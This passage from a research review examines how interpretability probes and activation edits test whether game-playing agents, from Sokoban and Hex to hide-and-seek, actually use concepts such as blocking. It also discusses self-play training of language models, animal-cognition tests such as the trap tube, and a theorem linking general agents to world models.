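The probes on capture-the-flag and football players and the activity maps from XLand showed that the agents' networks carried certain information, but not whether the agents acted on it. To find out, a researcher has to change that information inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example from Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe can reconstruct the board position from the network's activations. If someone edits the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves shift towards those that would be legal in that position, so the network must be using the position information in its activations.

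Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the hide-and-seek agents. The nearest studies used a box-pushing puzzle, board games, a cooking game and StarCraft battles.

### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the three layers in its network keeps 32 activations for every square of the board, and the layers run three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick".

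The researchers guessed that an agent planning in this world would keep track of individual squares. They therefore probed for two concepts at each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take five values: up, down, left, right and never.

Probes given the activations of a square and its eight neighbours did only slightly better than probes given those of the square alone. The network evidently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns, so the researchers could draw the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps.

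These routes developed over the ticks, several at a time, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent began with a route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one or chose another target for the box. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes predicted its later behaviour better and it solved more levels. Across versions of the network saved early in training, the number of extra levels solved after the pause correlated with how well the probes could read the two concepts.

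### Sending the agent the long way round

The arrows could still have been a by-product of some other process that chose the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the activations at particular squares:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of activations at a square, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for the answer the edit is meant to produce. In the earlier doorway example, g = (2, −1) and the weights for "open" are (−1, 1). Adding those weights once gives (1, 0), which lowers the score for "blocked" from 1.5 to 1 and raises the score for "open" from −3 to −1, so "blocked" still scores higher. Adding them twice gives (0, 1), and "open" then scores 1 against 0.5 for "blocked". An edit in the right direction can therefore be too weak to change the probe's answer.

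In the Sokoban levels, the researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route, so an edit that merely confused the agent counted as a failure. They tested 200 levels where the long route made the agent walk further and 200 where it made the agent push a box further. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar overall size.

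| Edited layer | Longer walk: probe's weights | Longer walk: random weights | Longer push: probe's weights | Longer push: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often. Their success on the longer walks varied so much that, in every layer, at least one of the five sets of random weights must have redirected the agent in over 40% of levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Without the random edits as a control, the effect of the concept would have looked larger than it was. The clearest result is for pushing boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

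This is strong evidence that the agent uses its plan, because the researchers predicted which route it would take, not just that it would do worse. The agent represents what it will do with a box, but because it plays alone, it never has to consider what the box will stop another agent from doing.

### An obstacle to the agent's own plan

A similar Sokoban network contains something closer to "blocked". In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the network's plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels with one activation per square, and many of these channels represent movement in a single direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

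The plan spreads from square to square through the network's learned weights. At a wall, the network adds a negative value that stops the spread. This value can travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop. The network therefore represents that a route is closed, and this representation affects the rest of the plan.

To check that the agent depended on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had carried over from earlier moves. Erasing 59 channels that held parts of paths lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number erased.

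They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded over long distances. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

A hider that barricades a door has to represent how an obstacle affects the seeker's route, whereas the Sokoban agent represents walls as obstacles on its own route. The hider may also want to keep its own way clear. A network could in principle use the same mechanism for both, but training on a single-agent puzzle doesn't reward it for applying that mechanism to another agent.

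### Blocking an opponent in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. The game can't end in a draw, so completing your own chain is the same as blocking your opponent's.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that had learned Hex by self-play on a 9-by-9 board. They tested nine concepts that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

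For each concept, the researchers fitted linear probes on 2,500 artificial boards. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then tested behaviour on 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, the opponent threatens to complete a chain through the bridge, and the program loses unless it fills the remaining cell.

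By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all seven concepts that help a player connect pieces. However, Lovering and colleagues note that all of these tests could be seen as requiring the program to interrupt a chain that is about to win. So the program might pass several of them through a general habit of stopping immediate threats. That habit would be a kind of blocking, but much broader than the nine concepts on the list.

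AlphaZero also chooses its moves through a network-guided search of possible continuations. Its behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Apparently, the search produced moves that used the concepts first, and the network learned the concepts later by being trained to imitate the search. So a program can block correctly before its network represents the relevant pattern well.

Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to detect in the network's final layers, and patterns that would only help later in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that urgent patterns may affect the choice of move more directly. A researcher looking for the concept "blocked" in a hider's network should therefore search several layers, and should expect different results for a door that needs closing now and one that can wait.

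The two remaining concepts concern cells that a player shouldn't fill. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead. AlphaZero still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes also detected these concepts less accurately. A wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already won, so training did little to discourage such moves. Similarly, a hider that keeps moving boxes inside a sealed fort may still represent the fort as sealed.

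Lovering and colleagues did not change the network's activations, so they could not show that a mistake in recognising a pattern causes a mistake in using it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) does change them, using activation patching, which replaces activations in one chess position with those from another. It reports that activations on the squares where certain future moves will land have an unusually large effect on the network's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles on which a chess network ends up preferring a wrong move, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. A hider might similarly register that a door is open and still follow a stronger habit of locking the nearest box.

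### Policies with named concepts inside

Another approach is to build the concepts into the agent. In Grupen's concept bottleneck policies, one part of the network turns an observation o into estimates of named concepts, f(o), and a second part chooses an action a from those estimates alone:

π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o))

The concepts the agents estimate include the positions and orientations of the other players. Training adds a penalty for wrong estimates to the usual objective, using the correct values from the simulator. Because every decision passes through these concepts, a researcher can override one and measure how much reward the agents lose.

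Grupen first tried this in a two-player cooking game where each side of the kitchen had a full set of equipment. In one trained pair, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. When Grupen overrode what these agents knew about each other, their reward collapsed. The same change did no harm to another pair, whose agents cooked separately. Both pairs could do the job, so the final reward alone would not have been enough to tell which pair was cooperating.

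Overriding the concepts one by one showed that the cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way their partner was facing. Overrides using orientations from real games gave consistent results, so the finding was not just an artifact of using an unnatural value.

The method came closest to testing for blocking in a game of two-on-two capture the flag. Grupen examined the red team just after it had found a winning strategy. One red agent did worse only when the override affected its information about itself, its own flag or the blue attacker. The other depended on information about both flags and all the other players. Grupen concluded that the first was defending the base and the second was attacking, and watching them play confirmed this. The defender clearly used information about the attacker, but the loss of reward doesn't show whether it blocked the attacker or stopped it another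 way.

These results cannot show that ordinary training would have produced the same concepts. The designers chose the list of concepts, trained the network to estimate each one, and let observations affect actions only through those estimates. When Grupen removed orientation from the list and trained new cooks, the new cooks came to rely on whether their partner was carrying soup. The concepts the agents used therefore depended partly on which ones the designers provided. Adding "this doorway is blocked" to a hider's list would show whether that information is useful for hiding, but the hider would have learned the concept from labels rather than from play.

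In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) raise the related objection that such designs can fail to capture emergent behaviour. They recommend examining ordinary networks after training, and say that work on interpreting agents trained together is still "anecdotal".

### Switching off unlabelled concepts in StarCraft

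Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, removed the labels but kept the bottleneck. Each of their agents has 16 slots for concepts, and training determines what goes into them. Every slot has one list of numbers for when its concept is present, c⁺, and another for when it is absent, c⁻. The network estimates a probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

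After training, the researchers named 11 of the slots by finding the part of the observation that each affected most. They then forced one slot at a time off (p = 0) or on (p = 1) in battles of three units against five enemies. With no slot forced, the agents won every battle. The table gives their win rates for nine of the slots.

| What the slot appears to track | Forced off | Forced on |
|---|---|---|
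| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Direction of movement | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten battles. A team with a true win rate of 90% will win all ten about a third of the time, so the results for the teammates are compatible with no effect. The drops to 0% and 10% are too large to be due to chance.

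It is less clear what those falls mean. All five enemies are of the same type, yet losing track of the third was disastrous and losing track of the fifth was not, so the slot named after enemy 3 may also hold something else the agents need. This is hard to rule out because the naming method assigned each part of the observation to a different slot, even if no slot represented that part cleanly. Sun and colleagues have better evidence for the name of the enemy 1 slot. Over one battle, the slot's activity fell when that enemy was far away and dropped sharply when the enemy died.

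These agents had more freedom than Grupen's policies to organise information. But their training also required them to reconstruct their observations from the slots, so the slots had to encode information about enemies whether or not it helped the agents fight. Tracking an enemy's position is also only part of blocking, which depends on where the enemy is trying to go as well. There was no autocurriculum, because the opponent was StarCraft's built-in program.

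### When one altered move changes the whole game

In Sokoban, only the agent moves anything, so a change in the outcome comes from the agent's own later choices. In a game with several players, changing one agent's action changes what the others see and do, which changes what the first agent sees, and so on until the game ends.

In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Grupen found that one agent had learned to watch the player who cleaned the river to find out where apples would appear. Overriding concepts in this agent misled it, and it accidentally collided with a third agent. The rewards of the two agents that collided changed together, so from the rewards alone they seemed to have been cooperating.

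Replaying a recorded game can show how an edit to the agent's network changes each decision, but the other players' recorded moves still respond to what the agent did before the edit. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore let the game run afresh after each edit. Their players were language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses between two actions in every round and sees what the other did. Before choosing, the players exchanged short messages.

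The researchers found a direction d, a list of numbers of length 1, that separated the activations after messages about mutual benefit from those after messages about putting oneself first. They removed it from the activations h before every choice of action:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The component of h along d becomes zero, and the rest of h stays the same.

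In one model, this raised the rate at which players switched actions between rounds from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident in each choice, so someone looking at a single round could easily have missed the problem. However, Lorè and colleagues did not test removing a random direction, so part of the effect may have come from removing any direction. The Sokoban results are a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

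Whole games reveal the total effect of an edit but not how it came about. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. In hide-and-seek, one would play out three versions of the same game:

1. The hider leaves the doorway open.
2. The hider locks a box in it.
3. The hider locks the box and continues as in version 2, but the seeker makes the moves it made in version 1.

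The difference between versions 2 and 3 is the part of the box's effect that depends on how the seeker responds. Suppose the hider stays out of sight for 90 steps in version 1, 140 in version 2 and 138 in version 3. Leaving the door open shortens the hider's time out of sight by 50 steps, but only 2 of those depend on the seeker's response. The box works as a physical barrier, and would work nearly as well against a seeker that didn't notice it. If version 3 gave 95 steps instead, the box would protect the hider mainly by changing where the seeker goes.

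### A test for hide-and-seek agents

These studies contain most of what is needed to test blocking in a trained hider. The test could use the smaller arena, with one doorway in each of the room's two inner walls, one hider, one seeker, two boxes and no ramps.

The label would be "this opening is blocked". At each step, the simulator would search the opening for a path wide enough for a seeker. The simulator would label the opening as blocked only if it found no such path and the hider had locked the box in place.

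The probe should then face scenes that look alike but differ in whether the box keeps anyone out:

| Scene | Label for the doorway | Simpler rule that would give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Locked box fills the doorway | Blocked | none |
| Same box locked just beside the doorway | Open | "A box is near the door" |
| Same box locked in a niche of the same width, doorway empty | Open | "A box fills a gap" |

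The hider's position, the seeker's position and the number of locked boxes should be the same in all three. The researcher would fit one probe for each wall, varying the doorway's position along it, and test the probes with doorways in new positions. These probes would have to be more accurate than probes fitted to the raw observations and to an untrained network's activations.

The right activations would be harder to find in the hide-and-seek network than in Sokoban, where each square has its own activations. The embedding of each box might encode that the box is closing an opening. The network's memory might also hold this information, particularly when the hider has its back to the door.

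For the intervention, both doorways start open, and the researcher picks scenes in which the hider normally takes its first box to doorway A. While the hider carries the box, the researcher repeatedly shifts its activations from "A is open" towards "A is blocked". If the hider uses this concept, it should take the box to doorway B. Suppose it normally goes to A in 90 of 100 scenes. If it goes to B in 75 of them after the edit, but in only about 10 after random edits of the same size, the hider must be using the concept to decide where to build. If it drops the box or wanders, the edit has probably just disrupted it.

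The opposite edit is also worth trying. When A is already locked and B is open, editing the hider's activations to represent A as open should make it take its remaining box to A, where the box is useless.

Hide-and-seek suits this test better than most multiplayer games because the seeker can't react to the edit to the hider's network during the preparation phase. The researcher can record where the boxes are at step 96, stop the edit, and compare the rest of the game with an unedited game from the same start. The seeker should get in through doorway A more often, and the hider should lose points. If the researcher locks a box in doorway A at step 96 and the hider then scores as well as usual, the open doorway caused the loss, not general damage to the hider.

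To test reuse, a researcher would train the same hider further on a different task, such as keeping rolling balls out of a goal, then apply the edit found in hide-and-seek without fitting a new probe. If marking the goal as blocked makes the agent leave it uncovered, the network uses the same encoding to keep out both seekers and balls.

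## Hide-and-seek played by pretrained models

The hide-and-seek agents of 2019 started with random parameters, so they learned everything about walls and ramps by playing. In October 2026, *AgentGarten* revisited the game with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model that had already trained on a vast amount of human data. Before its first game, such a model can explain how to barricade a door, but it still has to learn how to build the barricade in a room it sees only through a camera.

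### One hider, one seeker and two playbooks

In this version, one hider arranges the scene and then hands control to one seeker. The hider can't respond once the search begins, so the game tests what the hider can set up in advance and leaves out most of the chasing.

A physics engine tracks the objects and computes the shapes visible from the agent's position. A video model then turns those shapes into a realistic first-person picture. The agents receive only these pictures. To act, an agent writes a short Python program that moves it or handles an object, then looks at the new pictures to see what happened.

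Each role has a playbook of short notes, with one lesson per file and code in some of the files. Both playbooks started empty. The agents played in rounds of five games with varying layouts. After each round, each role reviewed its own programs and the pictures it had been allowed to see, looked for mistakes and added notes for the next round. Learning therefore changes the notes rather than the network's parameters.

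By round 4, hiders were using movable panels to build shelters. By round 10, seekers were carrying a ramp to an inner wall and climbing over. In one game, a seeker leapt from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The retry is the most informative of these behaviours because the seeker changed the one thing that would fix the problem. It apparently worked out from a picture why its attempt had failed, whereas the XLand agent that built a ramp seemed to throw objects around until one landed usefully. But this is a single example, and a seeker that nudged the ramp after every failure would sometimes move it the right way by chance. Games in which the ramp is close enough but crooked would help to distinguish these explanations, since moving the ramp closer wouldn't help.

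### Four rounds and 25 million games

Shelters appeared after 4 rounds in *AgentGarten*, compared with 25 million games in 2019. The abstract calls this a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but in the body of the paper the researchers reject the numbers as a direct measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents had to learn physics and teamwork from nothing, though they were given exact positions. The pretrained agents already had abstract knowledge of objects, tools and geometry, but had to learn to apply it from pictures.

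This second view is much more convincing. A count that starts at the first game leaves out pretraining, where the model got most of what it needed. The two counts also measure different things. Baker and colleagues tracked when a strategy appeared in statistics over huge numbers of games, while the 2026 milestones come from one recorded run of at most 50 games up to round 10. *AgentGarten* doesn't report win rates for hide-and-seek or how many games included a shelter or a ramp crossing.

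Without those counts, it is hard to tell whether the agents improved at all. An agent that learns nothing between games but builds a shelter in 5% of them has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of building at least one by the end of round 4. If it also crosses a wall with a ramp in 5% of games, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once by the end of round 10. Running the same model for ten rounds with its playbook wiped after each would show how much the notes contributed, but the researchers don't report such a test.

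### What the model brought with it

The 2019 experiment is better evidence about where the behaviour came from, because its agents had no language and had never seen anyone build a fort. GPT-6 Astra could draw on human descriptions of forts, ladders and hiding places. It had probably also trained on accounts of the 2019 experiment, which are widely available online and describe the same strategies. Shelter building in the new game is not emergent in the sense used for the earlier agents, because the model may well have learned from written descriptions of it.

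The researchers say their task files, the instructions an agent gets before it plays, contain no solutions. They print these files for four other games but not for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether the instructions included hints about shelters or ramps.

Changing how the objects work would make practice matter more. If panels blocked movement but were transparent, or ramps were too slippery to climb, the usual human knowledge about them would mislead the agent. It would have to discover how they work by playing, and its playbook should then contain a lesson it could not have learned in pretraining.

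A simpler chase game offers a comparison that hide-and-seek lacks. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), GPT-4o wrote programs for a pursuer and an evader on an endless empty plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. In the basic version, GPT-4o received the current programs and their score against each other, then tried to improve each in turn until there were 250 per side. In the control, it received only the previous program, without a score.

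Without scores, the model wrote pursuers that beat two human-designed ones, but its evaders were poor. The version with scores produced the best evader of all. Dharna and colleagues suggest that chasing needs little practice if a model has already learned the textbook methods. Evading may benefit more from feedback, although the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

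The good evaders were simpler programs than the best pursuers. They mostly predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away from there, whereas the best pursuers searched through possible future moves. The difficulty of writing good evaders therefore probably wasn't why the control failed. Without scores, the model may have had no way to identify which of its plausible ideas worked. Some evaders invented imaginary objects to hide beside, because the model applied an idea of hiding it already had to an empty plane.

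*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) also had a language model evolve strategies for an adversarial game. The evolved programs predicted the paths of manoeuvring enemies to intercept them, kept players in their roles during a pursuit, and pulled back the defensive line as teammates were lost. The starting programs did none of this. But one of the innovations, a search over 23 possible headings, adapts a robotics method published in 1997, so a behaviour that is new to the starting programs may still be familiar to the model that writes the next ones.

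### Lessons that another agent can read

Baker and colleagues had to retrain their networks to test whether a skill was useful elsewhere. A playbook is reusable in the sense that any agent that understands the language can read it. In the four other games, each round's agents started in fresh conversations with the playbooks from earlier rounds, so they depended on what earlier agents had written down.

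| Game | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a dog engaged | Score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars swap ends of a one-lane bridge | Seconds needed | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Two dogs herd four sheep into a pen | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Clear and deliver rocks with a loader | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

Results improved in all four games, but each figure comes from a single attempt. The loader scored nothing in round 2, after its driver had inherited a playbook. The length of the bridge also varied between attempts, so a shorter bridge may explain some of the time saved in that game.

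The bridge is the game closest to blocking, because two cars can't pass each other on it. In the task file, the designers told the drivers that a car that had already arrived could still obstruct traffic, and where cars could pass. The drivers were therefore given the concept of blocking but had to learn the timing and steering. Both cars reached their goals in every round, including the first.

An agent may not use a lesson written in its playbook. Researchers can test this by editing the note, which is much easier than the equivalent test on activations. They could delete the seeker's note about ramps, or change it to recommend leaving a wide gap before the wall. If seekers then started falling short, they were following the note, but if nothing changed, they were probably relying on the model's prior knowledge or current observations.

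Each playbook in *AgentGarten* is specific to one world, and the paper leaves finding lessons that hold across several worlds to future work. A direct test of transfer would give the hider's playbook to fresh agents that have to enclose an object, as in OpenAI's Shelter Construction task. A second group of fresh agents would get no playbook, and a third would get one of equal length about herding sheep. The model may be able to build a shelter without any notes, so only an advantage over both of these groups would show that the hider had recorded something useful about barriers.

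### Self-play on games written in text

Self-play can also change a language model's parameters, as it changed those of the 2019 agents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It receives a reward R of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the advantage of its responses is

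A = R − b

where b is a running average of the results for that game and that side. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

With them, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model reached 39.7%. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit carried over from the games to mathematics. It may have, but mathematics problems often call for separate cases anyway, so the similar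 percentages are weak evidence by themselves.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only wins can't separate general reasoning from tricks such as remembering that a king beats a queen. When they reran the earlier method, it scored 45% on one mathematics competition, below the untrained model's 50%. They then had GPT-4 judge the reasoning in each game and gave more credit for abstract arguments, which raised the score to 60%. Because they rewarded abstraction directly, the model didn't develop it from competition alone.

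The most useful comparison comes from *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write 26 new games, checked that the games worked, and added the three earlier games to make 29 families. A larger model played these games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate its play before training by self-play. The alternatives in the table had the same larger model as their teacher, and those that kept the written reasoning also had the same amount of training text.

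| Training | Average on 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating moves without the reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating play on the three earlier games | 60.6% |
| Imitating solutions to problems that aren't games | 60.8% |
| Imitating play on the 29 families | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Imitation accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and problems with no opponent worked nearly as well as games. On another model, Mistral-Nemo, problems with no opponent beat games by 5.8 points. Variety helped, as it did in hide-and-seek. The average rose from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23, for the same amount of play. The largest gains were in logical deduction, followed by keeping track of positions and movements.

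These are gains in general reasoning, and none of the 13 tests measures whether a model understands blocking or hiding. *MARSHAL* (2025) comes a little closer to interaction because it trained models on both cooperative and competitive games, and they then did better in systems where several models work together. But it used only two-player games, and working well with other models is a much broader skill than understanding how to block another player.

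Of the new games that Liu and colleagues tested, Snake is the most relevant, because one snake's body can block another's path. Among the training games, blocking matters most in tic-tac-toe, where a player must fill the cell that would complete the opponent's line. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 28.1% of Snake games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 7.8% before training. Models trained only on poker or only on negotiation won 27.7% and 26.4%, so practice at blocking lines added almost nothing in these games. The tic-tac-toe model had a clearer advantage when the three models played each other, winning 56.0% of its games, but that could come from practice with any kind of grid.

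A better test would use two versions of the same new grid game, one where a player can win by cutting off the opponent and one where the players can't affect each other. If training on tic-tac-toe helped only in the first version, the model would have carried over something about blocking as well as a better way of reasoning about boards.

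## Whether the behaviour shows concepts, habits or goals

A hider that pushes a box into a doorway may be following a habit, such as putting the nearest box into the nearest gap. It may be using a concept of blocking to keep the seeker out. Or it may have come to pursue closed doorways for their own sake. All three would produce the same behaviour in the games the hider trained on, and researchers disagree about how much to infer from behaviour like this.

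### Terms borrowed from psychology

"Hiding" can mean that a wall stands between two players, or that one of them is trying not to be seen. The second meaning implies that the hider has some idea of what others see. "Tool use" is also ambiguous, because an agent may climb a ramp without having chosen it for what ramps can do.

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, don't object to describing machines with broad words such as "learning". They worry about richer terms such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (attributing mental states to others). Their concern also applies to "hiding" and "tool use", which they don't discuss, whenever these words imply that an agent knows what a seeker sees or what a ramp is for.

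Psychologists still disagree about when the richer terms apply to animals, which is one reason for caution. They have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. A chimpanzee that seems to understand that a rival has a false belief about where food is may only have learned that rivals go to the container they saw being filled.

Researchers designed experience-projection tasks to tell these apart. For example, an animal might look through two screens, find that only one is transparent, and then have to work out which would block a rival's view. It has never seen a rival behind either screen, so it can't rely on a learned rule about rivals. Hiders could take the same test with red and blue panels, as long as they had never met a seeker behind either colour.

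AI researchers have an advantage here because they can look inside the network. Shevlin and Halina reply that networks are hard to interpret, and that psychologists don't agree on what theory of mind consists of even in adult humans. Their reply is good for theory of mind but weaker for blocking, because a researcher can define blocking precisely in a simulator and then look for it in the network.

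They also warn that rich terms can suggest moral or legal conclusions, and that familiar words can obscure unfamiliar ways of processing information. In OpenAI's game, boxes block both sight and movement, so a hider's network might use one category for both, something like "sealed off". Probes for hiding and for blocking could then both score well, although neither word would quite describe what the network learned.

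Avoiding words such as "concept" and "goal" altogether would risk understating what the agents can do. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend using the methods of comparative cognition, the study of mental abilities across species, to avoid both understating and overstating what AI systems can do.

### The trap-tube test

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) explains how such methods could work for agents trained by reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a test that Seed and colleagues gave to rooks, using a transparent tube that contains food and a stick. The food comes out if the bird moves the stick in the right direction, but otherwise falls into a trap and is lost.

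A rook can learn by trial and error to get food out of a tube with a trap, without understanding how the tube works. For example, it might always pull the food away from the side with the trap. The researchers therefore gave the birds new tubes with the same working parts in different arrangements. A bird that had only learned to associate certain cues with food should fail. Some rooks succeeded within a few trials, which the researchers took as evidence that these birds understood what made the food move or fall.

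Shanahan and colleagues want a similarly strict standard for agents. An agent should solve the new task on its first attempt or within a few, and it hasn't passed if it needs further training. They would also find it unconvincing if the agent were trained on a test with one kind of container and then given the same test with another, and would prefer that it be trained on a quite different task.

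If an agent must succeed at a new task without training on it to show that it understands barriers, OpenAI's fine-tuned agents could not have shown this, however quickly they learned. The XLand agent that stopped a rolling ball comes closer to meeting this standard, because it had no training on that task. But the standard is strict, and it can exclude knowledge that an agent needs a little practice to use.

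Such an agent would need to understand what Shanahan and colleagues call the obstruction principle, that the surface of one solid object blocks another from passing through. The principle explains why a container keeps its contents in and why it is hard for an animal to leave an enclosure, which they describe as a container with the animal itself inside. A hider's fort keeps others out for the same reason. Someone who understands the principle can apply it to a nut, a fort or a fridge, but an animal that opens nuts well may not be able to apply what it knows to anything else.

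Even success with new objects can mislead. Keas, parrots from New Zealand, are very good at getting food out of unfamiliar objects, but they may be responding to cracks and seams like those on natural containers.

A version of the trap-tube test for ramps would vary appearance and function separately. Seekers could choose between a staircase that leads over the wall and a familiar ramp with an impassable lip at the top. A seeker with a learned routine would choose the ramp, while one that understood what ramps do should try the stairs. The seekers would have to learn from images, because OpenAI's agents received data in which ramps were already a separate type of object.

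### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that are good at enough different goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

Their theorem covers worlds with fixed rules and a finite number of states, in which an agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal, such as eventually reaching a certain state. A goal can also be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice of several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

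Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a shove moves a box into a doorway 80% of the time, and the agent always achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate, so δ is 0.2. The error in its prediction of the shove's success rate is at most 0.2 if it can handle goals with 11 steps, and at most about 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101 steps. So even an agent that often fails must encode accurate predictions if it can handle goals with enough steps.

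The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, the agent might have ten shoves, and its first move might commit it to one of two goals: at most k shoves succeed, or more than k succeed. If each shove works 80% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 7 and "at most k" from 8 onwards, so the probability can be inferred from where it switches.

Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover an agent's predictions about its environment from its behaviour if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. They also tested agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the conditions under which recovery is proven to work, but the recovered predictions were still accurate on average.

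*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* says that OpenAI Five, a system that played a team video game, seemed to anticipate its opponents only because it had met many similar situations in training. The theorem makes this common explanation of skilled play harder to defend for an agent with many goals. Even if the agent has only learned what to do in each situation for each goal, its responses taken together contain the predictions.

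An agent may contain a model of its environment in a form it doesn't use. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also meet the theorem's conditions.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even an ordinary policy can be viewed as containing an implicit world model. The theorem defines the term more narrowly, as a model that must predict what each action leads to.

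### Hide-and-seek has one goal, XLand has many

OpenAI's hiders play every game for the same reward and receive no description of a goal, so nobody can offer them the choices that the proof requires. They may still have a model, but the theorem can't show that they do. A hider that always locks the ramps would act the same whether seekers could climb a ramp in 30% or 90% of attempts, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which rate it expects.

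The game also breaks other conditions. Agents can't see behind walls, and a ramp that slips out of the arena can't be brought back. The seeker is part of the hider's environment, so the rules of that environment keep changing while the seeker learns. These rules are fixed after training, but what happens next depends partly on the seeker's memory, which the hider can't observe.

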